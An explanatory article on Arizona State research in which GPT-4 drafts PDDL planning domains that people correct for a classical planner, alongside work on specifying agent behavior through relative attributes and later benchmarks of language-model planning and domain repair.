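# Karthik Valmeekam and Lin Guan on planning models written by language models and on specifying agent behavior

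## The two papers and the problem they share

Specifying an AI agent's behavior means telling it what to do in a form it can act on. This is easier for some requests than others. If the owner of a household robot asks it to put the orange in the fridge, a programmer can write the desired outcome as a statement that is either true or false. It is harder to specify the manner in which the robot should act, as when the owner asks it to walk more softly at night. Most people would recognize a soft walk if they heard one, but few could define it in terms of foot speeds and forces. Knowledge that people can use but cannot spell out as a rule is called tacit.

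The two requests come from papers by Lin Guan, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati posted *Relative Behavioral Attributes* in October 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. It lets people adjust how an agent acts by asking for more or less of a named quality, such as softness of movement. In May 2023, the same three and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University followed with *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, written for the NeurIPS conference. This paper deals with outcomes rather than manner. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes a formal description of what each of the robot's actions requires and changes, people correct it, and a conventional planning program uses the corrected version.

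Guan is the first author of both papers, and he and Valmeekam are marked as equal contributors only on the world-model paper. The topics also match Guan's description of his dissertation, which was half about adapting language models to planning and half about more efficient ways for people to guide agents that learn by trial and error. Valmeekam completed a PhD under Kambhampati in November 2025 and has worked on Nova models at Amazon since June 2025.

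On his homepage, Valmeekam contrasts his group's work on language models with the hype about the models' planning and with people "panicking about them taking over the world". Neither paper takes a position on existential risk.

### Outcomes: the classical planning problem

The world-model paper uses the simplest formal version of planning, the classical planning problem. It has three parts, written $\mathcal{P} = \langle \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{G} \rangle$:

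- The domain $\mathcal{D}$ contains the predicates, which are named true-or-false facts about objects, and the actions.
- The initial state $\mathcal{I}$ fixes which of those facts are true at the start.
- The goal $\mathcal{G}$ lists what must be true at the end.

Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the facts the action makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from the initial state to reach a state where the goal holds. Actions never fail at random, and the planner knows the whole state from the beginning.

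Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Guan and colleagues illustrate it in the world-model paper with an action from Blocksworld, an old test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. The action, which puts a block down, reads as follows.

- `(:action PutDownBlock` gives the action its name.
- `:parameters (?x - block)` declares one blank to fill in. The question mark makes `?x` a variable, and the word after the dash restricts it to blocks.
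- `:precondition (and (robot-holding ?x))` sets the one requirement, that the robot has this block in its gripper. The word `and` joins conditions when there are several.
- `:effect` introduces four changes. The first, `(not (robot-holding ?x))`, makes it false that the robot is holding the block.
- `(block-clear ?x)` makes it true that the block has nothing on top of it.
- `(robot-hand-empty)` makes it true that the gripper is free.
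- `(block-on-table ?x)` makes it true that the block is on the table.

To use the action, a planner replaces the variable with a particular block, say a red one. It can then compute the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ by removing the facts that the action makes false and adding the ones that it makes true:

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathit{del}) \cup \mathit{add}$$

Here $\mathit{del}$ contains one fact and $\mathit{add}$ contains three. All other facts stay the same, so a blue block that was on the table is still there afterwards, and nobody has to write a rule for that. A planner can work out the result of any sequence of actions just by deleting and adding facts, without a robot or a physics simulation.

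The drawback is that the plan is only as good as the description. If the description of `PutDownBlock` left out the first effect, the planner would still treat the red block as held, even though it also treated the gripper as empty. It could then produce plans that are valid according to the description but impossible to carry out in a kitchen.

The orange task fits this scheme well. Its goal is a single fact, that the orange is in the fridge. In a sample plan from the world-model paper, the orange starts in a closed drawer and the robot needs eight steps. It goes to the fridge and opens it, goes to the drawer and opens that, picks up the orange, returns to the fridge, puts the orange in and closes the door. The first trip to the fridge is useful because this robot has one gripper and cannot open doors while holding the orange. If it fetched the orange first, it would have to put it down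 somewhere to open the fridge.

The scheme has no obvious way to represent a soft walk. A programmer could add a `walked-softly` predicate, but someone would still have to decide when it is true, which was the original problem.

### Why ask a language model for the rules and not the plan?

Valmeekam's better-known research is about why, in 2022 and 2023, it was a bad idea to have language models write plans, even if a model like GPT-4 knew enough about kitchens to describe a robot's actions. He and colleagues first posted *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, some months before the attributes paper. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues made the case most fully in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave several OpenAI models a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, asked for a plan, and checked the answer with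 VAL, a program that tests whether a plan works. GPT-4 did best, with about 12% of its plans correct on average.

That number is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a language model that solves more tasks than prize-winning classical planners. But the older number explains the design of the world-model paper, so what went into it still matters.

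Results varied widely around the average. On ordinary Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 when the prompt was in plain English and included one worked example. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the domain by replacing the names of actions and predicates with random strings, GPT-4 solved 12 of 600. The disguised problems are no different to a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

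Extra training did not make the approach work either. After the team fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved 122 of 600 new ones. People who tried the ordinary version did much better than the models. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns in familiar words rather than working through the consequences of actions. The disguised problems are good evidence that this was true of the 2023 models.

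The same study also contains the idea that leads to the world-model paper. It divides planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each one needs and what it changes. The second is choosing and ordering actions so that each makes the next possible and none undoes an earlier one. The first job takes broad knowledge of the world, which a model trained on much of the web has. The second takes search through many combinations, and here the models failed. Classical planners search very well, but only after a human expert has written down the domain, which is slow and specialized work. It therefore made sense to try having the language model write the domain and the planner do the search.

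Guan and colleagues add two practical complaints about using a language model as the planner. Feedback on its plans usually arrives only after the agent has begun to carry them out, which is a problem if there is no faithful simulator and the agent is a real robot. The models of the time also tended to repeat a mistake in slightly different circumstances, so users had to keep making the same correction. A person can inspect an explicit description of the actions before the robot moves. If the description allows the robot to open the fridge with its gripper full, the person can correct that one rule, and the correction will apply to every later plan.

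### Manner: rewards and comparisons

For behavior that is hard to state as a goal, researchers more often use a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to what the agent does at each moment. The agent tries out behaviors, or selects among those it already has, and keeps the one with the highest total score. The person who writes the rule doesn't have to tell the agent how to move, but the agent will maximize what the rule measures even if that person intended something else.

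In the attributes paper, Guan and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated humanoid whose carefully designed reward combines several measurable quantities, including its speed and the force it uses. An agent that maximizes this reward learns to run at the requested speed, but it runs in a way that no person would. The obvious fix is to add a term for moving like a human, but hardly anyone knows how to write that term.

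Learning the reward from preference comparisons avoids the problem. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network scores every moment of each clip, and the difference between the clips' total scores is used to predict how likely the person is to prefer one over the other. Under the standard formula, equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a 1-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip about 73%, and a 3-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions agree with the person's choices, and the network then serves as the reward function. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which AI companies also use to train chatbots.

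The advantage is that the person only has to recognize good behavior. The weakness, in Guan and colleagues' view, is that each answer conveys little. The robot's owner might watch two clips of it crossing the hall and prefer the second because the footsteps are quieter, but she can report only which clip she prefers. Her answer doesn't show whether she liked the softness, the shorter steps or the slower pace, and the network may need many more pairs to learn which. The learned scores also don't help the next owner much, because they reflect one person's taste and sit inside a network that nobody can read.

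Yet the owner could have asked for more softness even though she could not have defined it. She would need a definition to write a reward, and a bare comparison would leave out a request she could easily have made. The attributes paper tries to use such requests by turning words like "softer" into adjustments of a learned reward.

### Symbols as a common language

The belief that people should be able to use their own words with a machine that does not use words internally predates both papers. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) set it out as a research program in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022. Guan, but not Valmeekam, is one of the five authors.

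AI researchers have long argued about whether an intelligent system has to reason with symbols, meaning discrete, nameable concepts, or can rely entirely on representations it learns for itself. Kambhampati and colleagues leave that question open but argue that people need symbols to deal with the system, whatever it uses inside. Without them, people would have to learn to read the system's internal representations or exchange raw material with it, such as images, videos and recordings of movement. They think this would put an intolerable mental load on people in any complicated task. They note that people coin terms even for largely tacit skills, as basketball players do for their moves.

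So they propose a layer of shared vocabulary between the person and the agent. The agent still makes decisions in its own way, but it uses this layer to accept advice and explain its choices in concepts the person already understands. They particularly criticize comparing clips as a way to give advice that a person could simply state, calling it possible in principle but "wildly cumbersome". They don't want to abolish it, and they accept that some preferences are tacit.

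This is a position paper, and it supports its claim about mental load more by argument than by measurement. The claim is hard to dispute for a request like "put the orange in the fridge", which is easier to state in words than to explain through pairs of videos. A vocabulary may help less when the concept is vague, since two people may mean different things by a soft walk. Kambhampati and colleagues recognize this, and they list as open problems where the vocabulary comes from, how to connect each word to what the agent perceives and does, and how to notice that a needed word is missing. They also expect the connection between words and data to be noisy at best.

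The two later papers take up different parts of that list. In the attributes paper, people supply the words, and the hard part is connecting a word like "softness" to recorded movement. In the world-model paper, GPT-4 has to supply the words, starting from an empty list of predicates. The symbols also have a larger role there than in the original proposal, because the planner makes its decisions using them alone.

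## How GPT-4 wrote and corrected a world model

In the world-model paper, Guan and colleagues start with a robot that already has skills, such as going to the fridge, opening a drawer or slicing an orange. Each skill comes with a short description in English, but the robot has no statement of when it can use the skill or what the skill changes. GPT-4 writes that statement in PDDL.

### The construction loop

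GPT-4 works on one action at a time. For each action it receives a prompt with five parts:

- **Instructions.** These tell GPT-4, for example, to choose readable names and to treat "washed and heated" as two separate facts.
- **Examples from another domain.** The experiments always used two Blocksworld actions, so users never had to write an example themselves.
- **A description of the domain.** For the household robot, this explains that it has one gripper and needs a flat surface to work on small items. It also names the types of object, such as `furnitureAppliance` for tables and fridges, `householdObject` for small items, and `smallReceptacle` for small items that hold others, such as bowls.
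- **A description of the action.**
- **The list of predicates so far.** This list starts empty.

GPT-4 replies with the action's parameters, preconditions and effects. If it needs a predicate that is not on the list, it defines one and explains it in plain English. For example, it describes `(sliceable ?x)` as true if the object can be sliced. The program adds the new predicates to the list before sending the next prompt.

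The shared list matters because a planner treats two different names as two unrelated facts. If one action made `fridge-open` true and another required `refrigerator-opened`, the planner could not use the first action to make the second possible. By the end of the household domain, GPT-4 had defined 31 predicates.

GPT-4 works through the actions in order, so it may describe how to pick something up before it has described how to open a drawer. At that point, no predicate shows that furniture can be open or shut, and GPT-4 may write a pick-up action that works on an orange in a closed drawer. It adds the predicate `openable` only when it reaches the action for opening furniture. Guan and colleagues therefore run the whole process twice. On the second pass, GPT-4 has every predicate from the first pass in its prompt, and `openable` is a cue to require that the drawer be open. They expect this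 to help most with conditions the user has not mentioned, but they do not report how many errors the second pass removed.

They also considered putting all the actions into one prompt, which might have given GPT-4 a better overall view. They decided against it because the prompt could have become too long for the model, especially since later corrections were added to the same conversation.

Users can choose how much to explain about an action. If they say only that it heats food in a microwave, GPT-4 must supply the conditions from its general knowledge. If they add that the food must be in a dish and the microwave door shut, GPT-4 mostly translates their description. The main experiment used descriptions with some of these conditions filled in, since engineers who build a skill usually know what it requires.

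### Correcting form and correcting facts

GPT-4's drafts can break the rules of PDDL, and programs can find most errors of this kind. Guan and colleagues wrote scripts that look for four common ones:

- a keyword from outside the basic version of PDDL
- a predicate with the same name as an object type
- a supposedly new predicate whose name is already on the list
- an object type that the prompt did not provide

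GPT-4's most common syntax error was reusing a name from the list. VAL, which checks PDDL files as well as plans, catches rarer errors, such as applying a predicate to the wrong type of object. The error message goes back to GPT-4, which tries again.

The method relies on people to check whether a rule is true of a real kitchen, since neither the scripts nor VAL can do this. Because every predicate has an English description, GPT-4 can translate an action into ordinary language for a user who doesn't know PDDL. The user's criticism is added to the original conversation, and GPT-4 rewrites the action.

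Users may not notice a missing condition until they see a plan, so Guan and colleagues suggest two ways to trace errors from plans. If the planner finds no plan, the user can propose one that should work. VAL then finds the first step whose preconditions do not hold, and the user inspects the actions up to that point. If the planner finds a plan that fails in practice, one of the actions up to the failure probably lacks a precondition or an effect.

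They did not test these suggestions. In the experiment, graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors. The results therefore show how well GPT-4 applies a correction, but not whether a robot's owner could have found the errors.

### Slicing an orange

One of the household actions shows how a correction works. The user's description says that the robot slices food with a knife, which it is already holding. The food must be sliceable and must be on a cutting board, which counts as a special kind of receptacle. The furniture underneath needs a flat, open surface. GPT-4's first version has four parameters: the food `?x`, the knife `?k`, the furniture `?y` and the cutting board `?z`, to which it gives the general type `householdObject`. It sets nine preconditions:

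- The robot is at the furniture and is holding the knife.
- The food is on the furniture: `(object-on ?x ?y)`.
- The board is on the furniture: `(object-on ?z ?y)`.
- The furniture has a flat surface.
- The food is sliceable and still whole.
- `?k` really is a knife, and `?z` really is a cutting board.

The effects are that the food stops being whole and becomes sliced. Most of this is right, but `(object-on ?x ?y)` wrongly requires the food to be on the counter itself, and no condition requires it to be on the board.

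GPT-4 also wrote an action for putting objects into receptacles, after which the object no longer counts as being on the furniture. If the robot correctly placed an orange on the board, the orange would no longer count as being on the counter, and the planner would treat it as impossible to slice, though it would allow slicing an orange lying next to the board.

The reviewer said that the board should have been a small receptacle and that the food should be on the board, not directly on the furniture. The board's wrong type had kept GPT-4 from stating the right condition for the food, because `object-in`, the predicate for being in a receptacle, accepts only a `smallReceptacle` as its container. In the revised version, GPT-4 changed the type of `?z` to `smallReceptacle`, replaced `(object-on ?x ?y)` with `(object-in ?x ?z)`, and left the rest unchanged.

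Guan and colleagues sent the same draft and criticisms to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. It made both changes, but it also replaced `(cutting-board ?z)` with a condition that any small receptacle satisfies, so the robot could now slice an orange in a soup bowl.

### The May 2023 experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a household domain they designed and two domains from planning competitions. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Tyreworld, a robot changes a flat tire. The graduate students corrected every action, and the error count is the number of corrections they marked. The table also gives the size of each corrected model in parameters and literals, where a literal is one predicate, or its negation, in a precondition or effect.

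| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218+ |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94+ |

The plus signs mark models too muddled for an exact count. GPT-3.5-Turbo made at least 350 errors in total, and GPT-4 made 59, or about one for every seven parameters and literals. The method thus depended on one of the best language models available at the time.

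Of GPT-4's 59 errors, three were syntax errors and 56 were factual, mostly missing or wrong conditions. The syntax count leaves out the simple errors that the scripts caught, so it understates how many GPT-4 made. The factual count may overstate the problem, because it includes harmless redundancies and counts the same misunderstanding each time it recurs. About 20 of the 53 household errors involve stacking objects.

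GPT-4 often failed to account for something being on top of the object the robot was supposed to pick up, even when its list of predicates already included one for this. Guan and colleagues take this as a sign of weak spatial reasoning. Some errors came from a missing predicate. GPT-4 defined a predicate for an object being stacked on something, but none for what it was stacked on, so its action for unstacking never checked that the top object was on the bottom one. A planner could lift a book off one pile and then treat a book in another pile on the same table as uncovered.

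GPT-4 also wrote contradictory effects, though rarely. In its action for mashing food in a blender, the food both stayed in the container and left it. A planner that deletes facts before adding new ones would not detect the conflict and would leave the food in the blender, which is what the user had asked for.

Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages. In one case the reviewer had to repeat a criticism, and in two others GPT-4 introduced a new error while fixing an old one. The messages didn't have to be technical. When a reviewer pointed out that planes can land only at airports, GPT-4 created an `airport` predicate and required both the departure point and the destination to be airports. GPT-3.5-Turbo required this only of the destination.

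In a further test on the household domain, users gave minimal descriptions and GPT-4 had to propose the conditions itself. The reviewers found about 45 errors. They judged these drafts only by whether the actions fitted together, not by whether they matched conditions the user had stated, so the result does not mean that GPT-4 did better with less information.

### Broader tests and the role of people

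The world-model paper covers only three domains, and only one was new. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) list it among studies that judge a model by whether a planner succeeds with it, and they object that this makes specific faults hard to identify. This description fits the paper's planning experiments but overlooks its error counts, for which experts read every action.

The benchmark is broader, with 101 test domains, and it does not need expert readers for scoring because a program compares each precondition and effect with a reference version. The F1 score is high only if a world model includes most of the right conditions and few wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 16 language models, scored 57.6% on preconditions and 58.8% on effects. With up to three attempts to fix syntax errors, it reached 65.0% and 67.3%.

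These scores look much worse than GPT-4's results in 2023, but the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues give the models the predicates but deliberately leave the preconditions and effects out of the descriptions, and restoring these improved the results. A file that a PDDL parser rejects also scores zero, so syntax errors account for part of the shortfall. Hu and colleagues examined one model's errors by hand and found that most were omitted preconditions or effects, as in the earlier experiment.

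Their more worrying finding came from testing GPT-4's memory of existing PDDL files. They gave it the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a file and measured how closely its continuation matched the real one. The overlap was 0.47 for domains from earlier work, including the world-model paper, and 0.04 for their own domains. GPT-4 may therefore have partly remembered Logistics and Tyreworld, where it made only six errors. It made the other 53 in the household domain, which was new but also more complicated, so memory can't explain the whole difference.

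Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, object to the reliance on people, whose feedback they consider sometimes unreliable and impossible to scale. They let the environment correct the model instead. Their program takes random sequences of actions that work in the environment and checks whether the generated model allows them. It also does the reverse, trying out sequences that the model allows. If $a$ is the share that succeeds in one direction and $b$ the share in the other, the model's score is

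$$m = \frac{2}{1/a + 1/b}$$

This formula gives a low score to models that are too permissive. A model with no preconditions would allow every sequence, so $a$ would be 1. If only 2% of its own sequences worked in the environment, an ordinary average would be 0.51, but $m$ would be about 0.04. When a sequence fails, the program sends GPT-4 the failed action and a description of the situation, and GPT-4 revises the model.

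Mahdavi and colleagues solved an average of 66% of tasks, taking the best of four runs in each of ten domains, compared with 29% when GPT-4 planned directly. Their method requires that the agent be able to try random actions and observe which ones fail. That is easy in software but could break plates in a kitchen, and avoiding such trial and error was one reason for writing an explicit model.

Feedback from an environment also shows only what is possible. A robot can slice an orange on a wooden countertop, so the environment would not register an error. The rule about the cutting board reflects what the owner wants, so a person has to state it. People are harder to replace for rules like this than for rules about whether a drawer must be open. The 2023 work used 59 messages for 41 actions, which suggests that the effort is modest once somebody has found the errors.

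### Writing and repairing models in 2026

Three studies from 2026 show how far the work can go without human reviewers. None tested the strongest models available, so their numbers probably understate what is possible.

In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (April 2026), Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues replaced the reviewers with two kinds of automatic feedback. One comes from plans that work in the correct domain and should also work in the generated model. The other comes from landmarks, here meaning sets of actions from which every successful plan must include at least one. They scored each generated model by how often its plans work in the correct domain and the correct domain's plans work in it. The small OpenAI model gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback and up to 72% with it. Across eight domains and 160 runs, the number of perfect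 scores rose from 17 to at most 35.

When the program combined both kinds of feedback and searched among the possible revisions, it got a perfect score at least once in every domain, though in only one run out of 20 in the hardest. The feedback is automatic only after somebody has provided problems and working plans. Guan and colleagues had suggested asking users for something similar, and providing these may be easier for a robot's owner than checking preconditions.

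In August, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave the model more freedom in *PDDLCoder*. Their agent writes and edits PDDL files and decides when to call VAL or the planner Fast Downward. It can also ask a second language-model agent to compare the resulting plan with the original description. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains. With the same model, the best earlier PDDL generator reached 45.3% and direct planning reached 74.5%.

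Without the second agent, the overall result fell by about 21 percentage points, and success in a new domain where a robot sorts rings onto pegs fell from 93.3% to 40%. The PDDL often allowed the robot to move a ring that was underneath another one, much the same mistake that GPT-4 had made with stacked objects three years earlier. The choice of language model mattered even more, and Llama 4 Scout solved none of the problems. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration once and measured only whether the final plans worked, so a world model with a faulty rule could pass if no plan depended on that rule.

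Repairing a world model is a separate skill from writing one. In August, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested repair in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, using 12 competition domains with conditions randomly added or removed. They compared language models with a conventional program that looks for the smallest set of changes that passes every test. The tests include plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. The conventional program always passes them, but it ignores the meaning of names, so it often picks changes that no person would have made. Its repairs matched the true ones with an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.87 for the best language model, GLM 5.2.

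At default settings, the best score rose from 0.53 among 2025 models to 0.85 among 2026 models. These domains are public, though, so the models may have remembered some of the answers. Plausible repairs also did not always pass the tests. GLM 5.2's best-matching repairs passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. When the models were shown the tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the best average, 92%, but the result in that domain was still 6%. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore propose that a language model rank the possible repairs by plausibility, while a conventional program ensures that the chosen set passes every test.

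## Planning with the corrected world model

A corrected world model describes what the robot can do, but a planner also needs a starting point and a goal. In the 2023 experiment, Guan and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew the starting point and supplied it as a list of facts, such as which doors were open and where the orange was. They suggest that a real robot could build this list by showing its camera images to a vision-language model and asking whether each predicate is true. The goal comes from the user's instruction.

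### Two routes from an instruction to a plan

On the first route, GPT-4 translates the instruction into a goal specification. Its prompt lists the objects and the only predicates it may use, and includes one example from Blocksworld. For "put the orange in the fridge", the goal could be `(object-on orange_1 fridge_1)`, because GPT-4 had defined `object-on` to cover things inside furniture as well as on it. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of actions that makes this fact true.

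On the second route, GPT-4 writes the plan as well, and the world model is there to check it. The prompt follows ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between short written thoughts and actions. It contains two example plans and an English version of every action's preconditions and effects, which a language model translated from the corrected PDDL. VAL then goes through GPT-4's plan step by step and can detect three kinds of fault:

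- an action whose preconditions do not hold
- an action applied to an invalid object
- a goal condition that is still false at the end

GPT-4 receives a plain-English description of the fault and revises the plan. Guan and colleagues capped feedback at eight rounds per task because they had limited access to GPT-4.

In one task, the robot had to put a fork, a spoon and a knife on the dining table. GPT-4's 20-step plan failed at step 10, where the robot was supposed to take the spoon out of a lunch box in the fridge. VAL found that the lunch box was closed and that the fridge had no flat surface to work on. The robot would have had to carry the lunch box to a counter and open it there. GPT-4's plan didn't meet these two requirements, although both were in its prompt.

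### Results on 48 tasks

Guan and colleagues compared the two routes with GPT-4 planning on its own. They used 27 Household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-4 translates the goal, Fast Downward plans | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 alone usually failed because it ignored preconditions. Feedback from VAL tripled its success rate in the Household domain, but GPT-4 often resubmitted the same faulty plan. Sometimes it introduced a new error while fixing an old one. Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had translated the goal incorrectly.

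In these tests, people had already corrected the world models, and the initial states were complete and accurate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a planner searched better than GPT-4 when both had the right rules. It doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in a home if it misjudged what was in the fridge or if nobody had noticed a faulty rule.

The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. No whole number of tasks out of 27 gives 95%, since 25 would be 93% and 26 would be 96%. The rates are described as averages, which could explain this if some tasks were run more than once. According to the abstract, the corrected models solved 48 tasks, but 48 is the number attempted, and the Household result implies some failures. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

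### Translating the goal

Goal translation was the only step that failed on the first route, and newer models seem to do it well. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 90 plain-language goals to translate into PDDL. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote the goals for eight domains, four of them inspired by video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files.

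Half of the goals had no correct translation, for example because the domain lacked a necessary predicate. For these, the model was supposed to say that it could not express the goal. The six models answered between 92% and 96% of the 90 requests correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. All six date from 2025, so current models may do better. The September 2026 results are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones because the tasks and domains differ.

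Each model wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 requests it should have declined. This mistake is worse than an unnecessary refusal because the planner would then find a valid plan for something the user had not asked for. Balyo and colleagues saw many more such mistakes before they added a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The 2023 prompt had no such list and did not tell GPT-4 what to do if the predicates were insufficient. If the robot's owner had asked it to put the orange away and walk softly, GPT-4 could have translated only the first half of the request.

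### What the correctness guarantee covers

Classical planners are attractive partly because they are sound, meaning every plan they return works under the world model. Guan and colleagues describe this as a correctness guarantee. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the world model.

GPT-4's uncorrected Logistics action for flying a plane shows what can go wrong. It had four preconditions:

- `(plane-at ?a ?from)` requires the plane to be at the departure point.
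- `(location-in-city ?from ?c1)` requires the departure point to be in the first city.
- `(location-in-city ?to ?c2)` requires the destination to be in the second city.
- `(not (= ?c1 ?c2))` requires the two cities to be different.

Nothing requires either end to be an airport. The reviewers corrected this before the planning experiment, but suppose that they had missed it. A package is at the airport in one city, along with a plane, and a customer wants it delivered to a shop in another city. The planner could return this plan:

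1. Load the package into the plane at the airport.
2. Fly the plane from the airport to the shop.
3. Unload the package at the shop.

The second step meets all four preconditions. It puts the plane at the shop in the model, so the third step is possible and the package ends up where the customer wants it. A real plane would have nowhere to land there, but VAL would accept the plan because it uses the same faulty world model as the planner.

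A correct plan needs at least six steps, because the package has to travel by truck from the second city's airport to the shop. A planner that looks for short plans would therefore choose the shorter, impossible plan. Missing preconditions are particularly dangerous because they often create shortcuts that a good search program will find.

An unnecessary precondition can instead keep the planner from finding a valid plan. In Tyreworld, GPT-4's first draft of the action for unfastening a wheel hub required the robot to be holding the nut while the nut was still on the hub. The robot couldn't get the nut without unfastening the hub first, so the planner would have found no way to change the tire. The user would learn about this problem before the robot did anything, whereas the missing airport condition might go unnoticed until a flight failed.

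Guan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that people could approve a wrong or undesirable world model, which could lead to bad plans and behavior. The second route offers no extra protection, because VAL can only enforce rules that somebody has written down.

### What the goal leaves out

A plan can also be correct and still not be what the user wanted. The sample plan for the orange ends with the robot closing the fridge. If the only stated goal is that the orange be in the fridge, a planner can stop one step earlier and leave the door open.

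Guan and colleagues saw something similar in the Household experiment. Fast Downward's plans occasionally had the robot put an unused knife on a toaster. The robot has one gripper, so it must put the knife down somewhere before picking up anything else. Unless the goal specifies where the knife should end up, a toaster is as valid a place for it as a countertop. GPT-4 rarely planned such steps, presumably because its training data included a lot of text about how people behave in kitchens.

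GPT-4 was also better at following a requested order. Some instructions told the robot to heat a potato before mashing it, or to take the fork first and the knife last. The existing predicates could not express these requests. The goal describes only the final state, and a table with a fork, a spoon and a knife on it looks the same whichever came first. Guan and colleagues read GPT-4's plans and found that all of them followed the requested order, including those the robot could not have carried out.

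A person can make a planner follow a given order of steps by adding predicates to the world model. For instance, placing the fork could make `fork-placed` true, and picking up the knife could require it. But someone has to anticipate the request and make that change, whereas GPT-4 needed only the instruction itself. Since a plan could be valid without following the order, the 95% success rate may overstate how often Fast Downward's plans satisfied the whole instruction.

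### LLM-Modulo

The second route became part of a broader proposal the following year. In the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues (2024) argue that language models should suggest plans and other programs should check them.

In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model writes a candidate plan and several critics examine it. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct. For a PDDL problem, a hard critic could be VAL with a world model obtained by the 2023 method. Soft critics judge qualities such as style or fit with a person's preferences, and may be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the process repeats until at least the hard critics all accept the plan.

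An expert helps write the world model only once for each domain, and the user helps fill in missing details only once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately avoid having people correct one plan after another, because this would take too much time and could make the language model look more capable than it is. They compare the danger to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners.

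Kambhampati and colleagues accept that when a classical planner can solve a problem, using one may be orders of magnitude more efficient than having a language model guess at plans. They argue for using LLM-Modulo on problems that are hard to write in a planner's language, such as planning a trip that must stay within a budget and include varied attractions. Writing separate programs to check such requirements is often easier than writing one planner that handles them all.

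The approach depends heavily on the language model's first guesses, because the model still has to produce a good plan however many bad ones VAL rejects. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but it reached only about 10% when the names in Blocksworld were disguised.

Soft critics might have caught the knife on the toaster. Guan followed up on this idea in 2024 with *Task Success is not Enough*, which tests whether models that can interpret video detect when an agent reaches its goal in an undesirable way. Such critics come with no guarantee, so they can supplement VAL but not replace it.

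### Can language models now search for plans?

Both the world-model paper and the LLM-Modulo paper assume that language models cannot reliably search for plans. That was reasonable given Valmeekam's tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but it is no longer true of the best models. Corrêa and colleagues first reported the change in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They created 360 new tasks in eight competition domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

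| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The last column gives the number of tasks solved after random strings replaced all the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with the names replaced. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized four domains from their structure, so it may have benefited from seeing similar problems in training. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, and such a small drop is hard to explain by memory alone.

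Despite the overall lead, results differed greatly between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Classical planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan, which this test did not require.

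In 2023, the most prominent reason for giving a world model to a planner was that language models could not search. Frontier models have largely overcome this, but they have not made the world model unnecessary. Corrêa and colleagues showed that a language model can now replace the planner Fast Downward. They gave every language model the complete PDDL domain and used VAL to discard invalid plans, so their results don't show that a language model can manage without a correct statement of the rules.

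The argument that one correction serves every later plan also holds, though in a weaker form. Lasting corrections may not require PDDL, because a capable language model might follow a plain-English note that planes can land only at airports. But there is no guarantee that it will, whereas if the rule is written in PDDL, VAL will reject, before execution, any plan that flies a plane to a shop.

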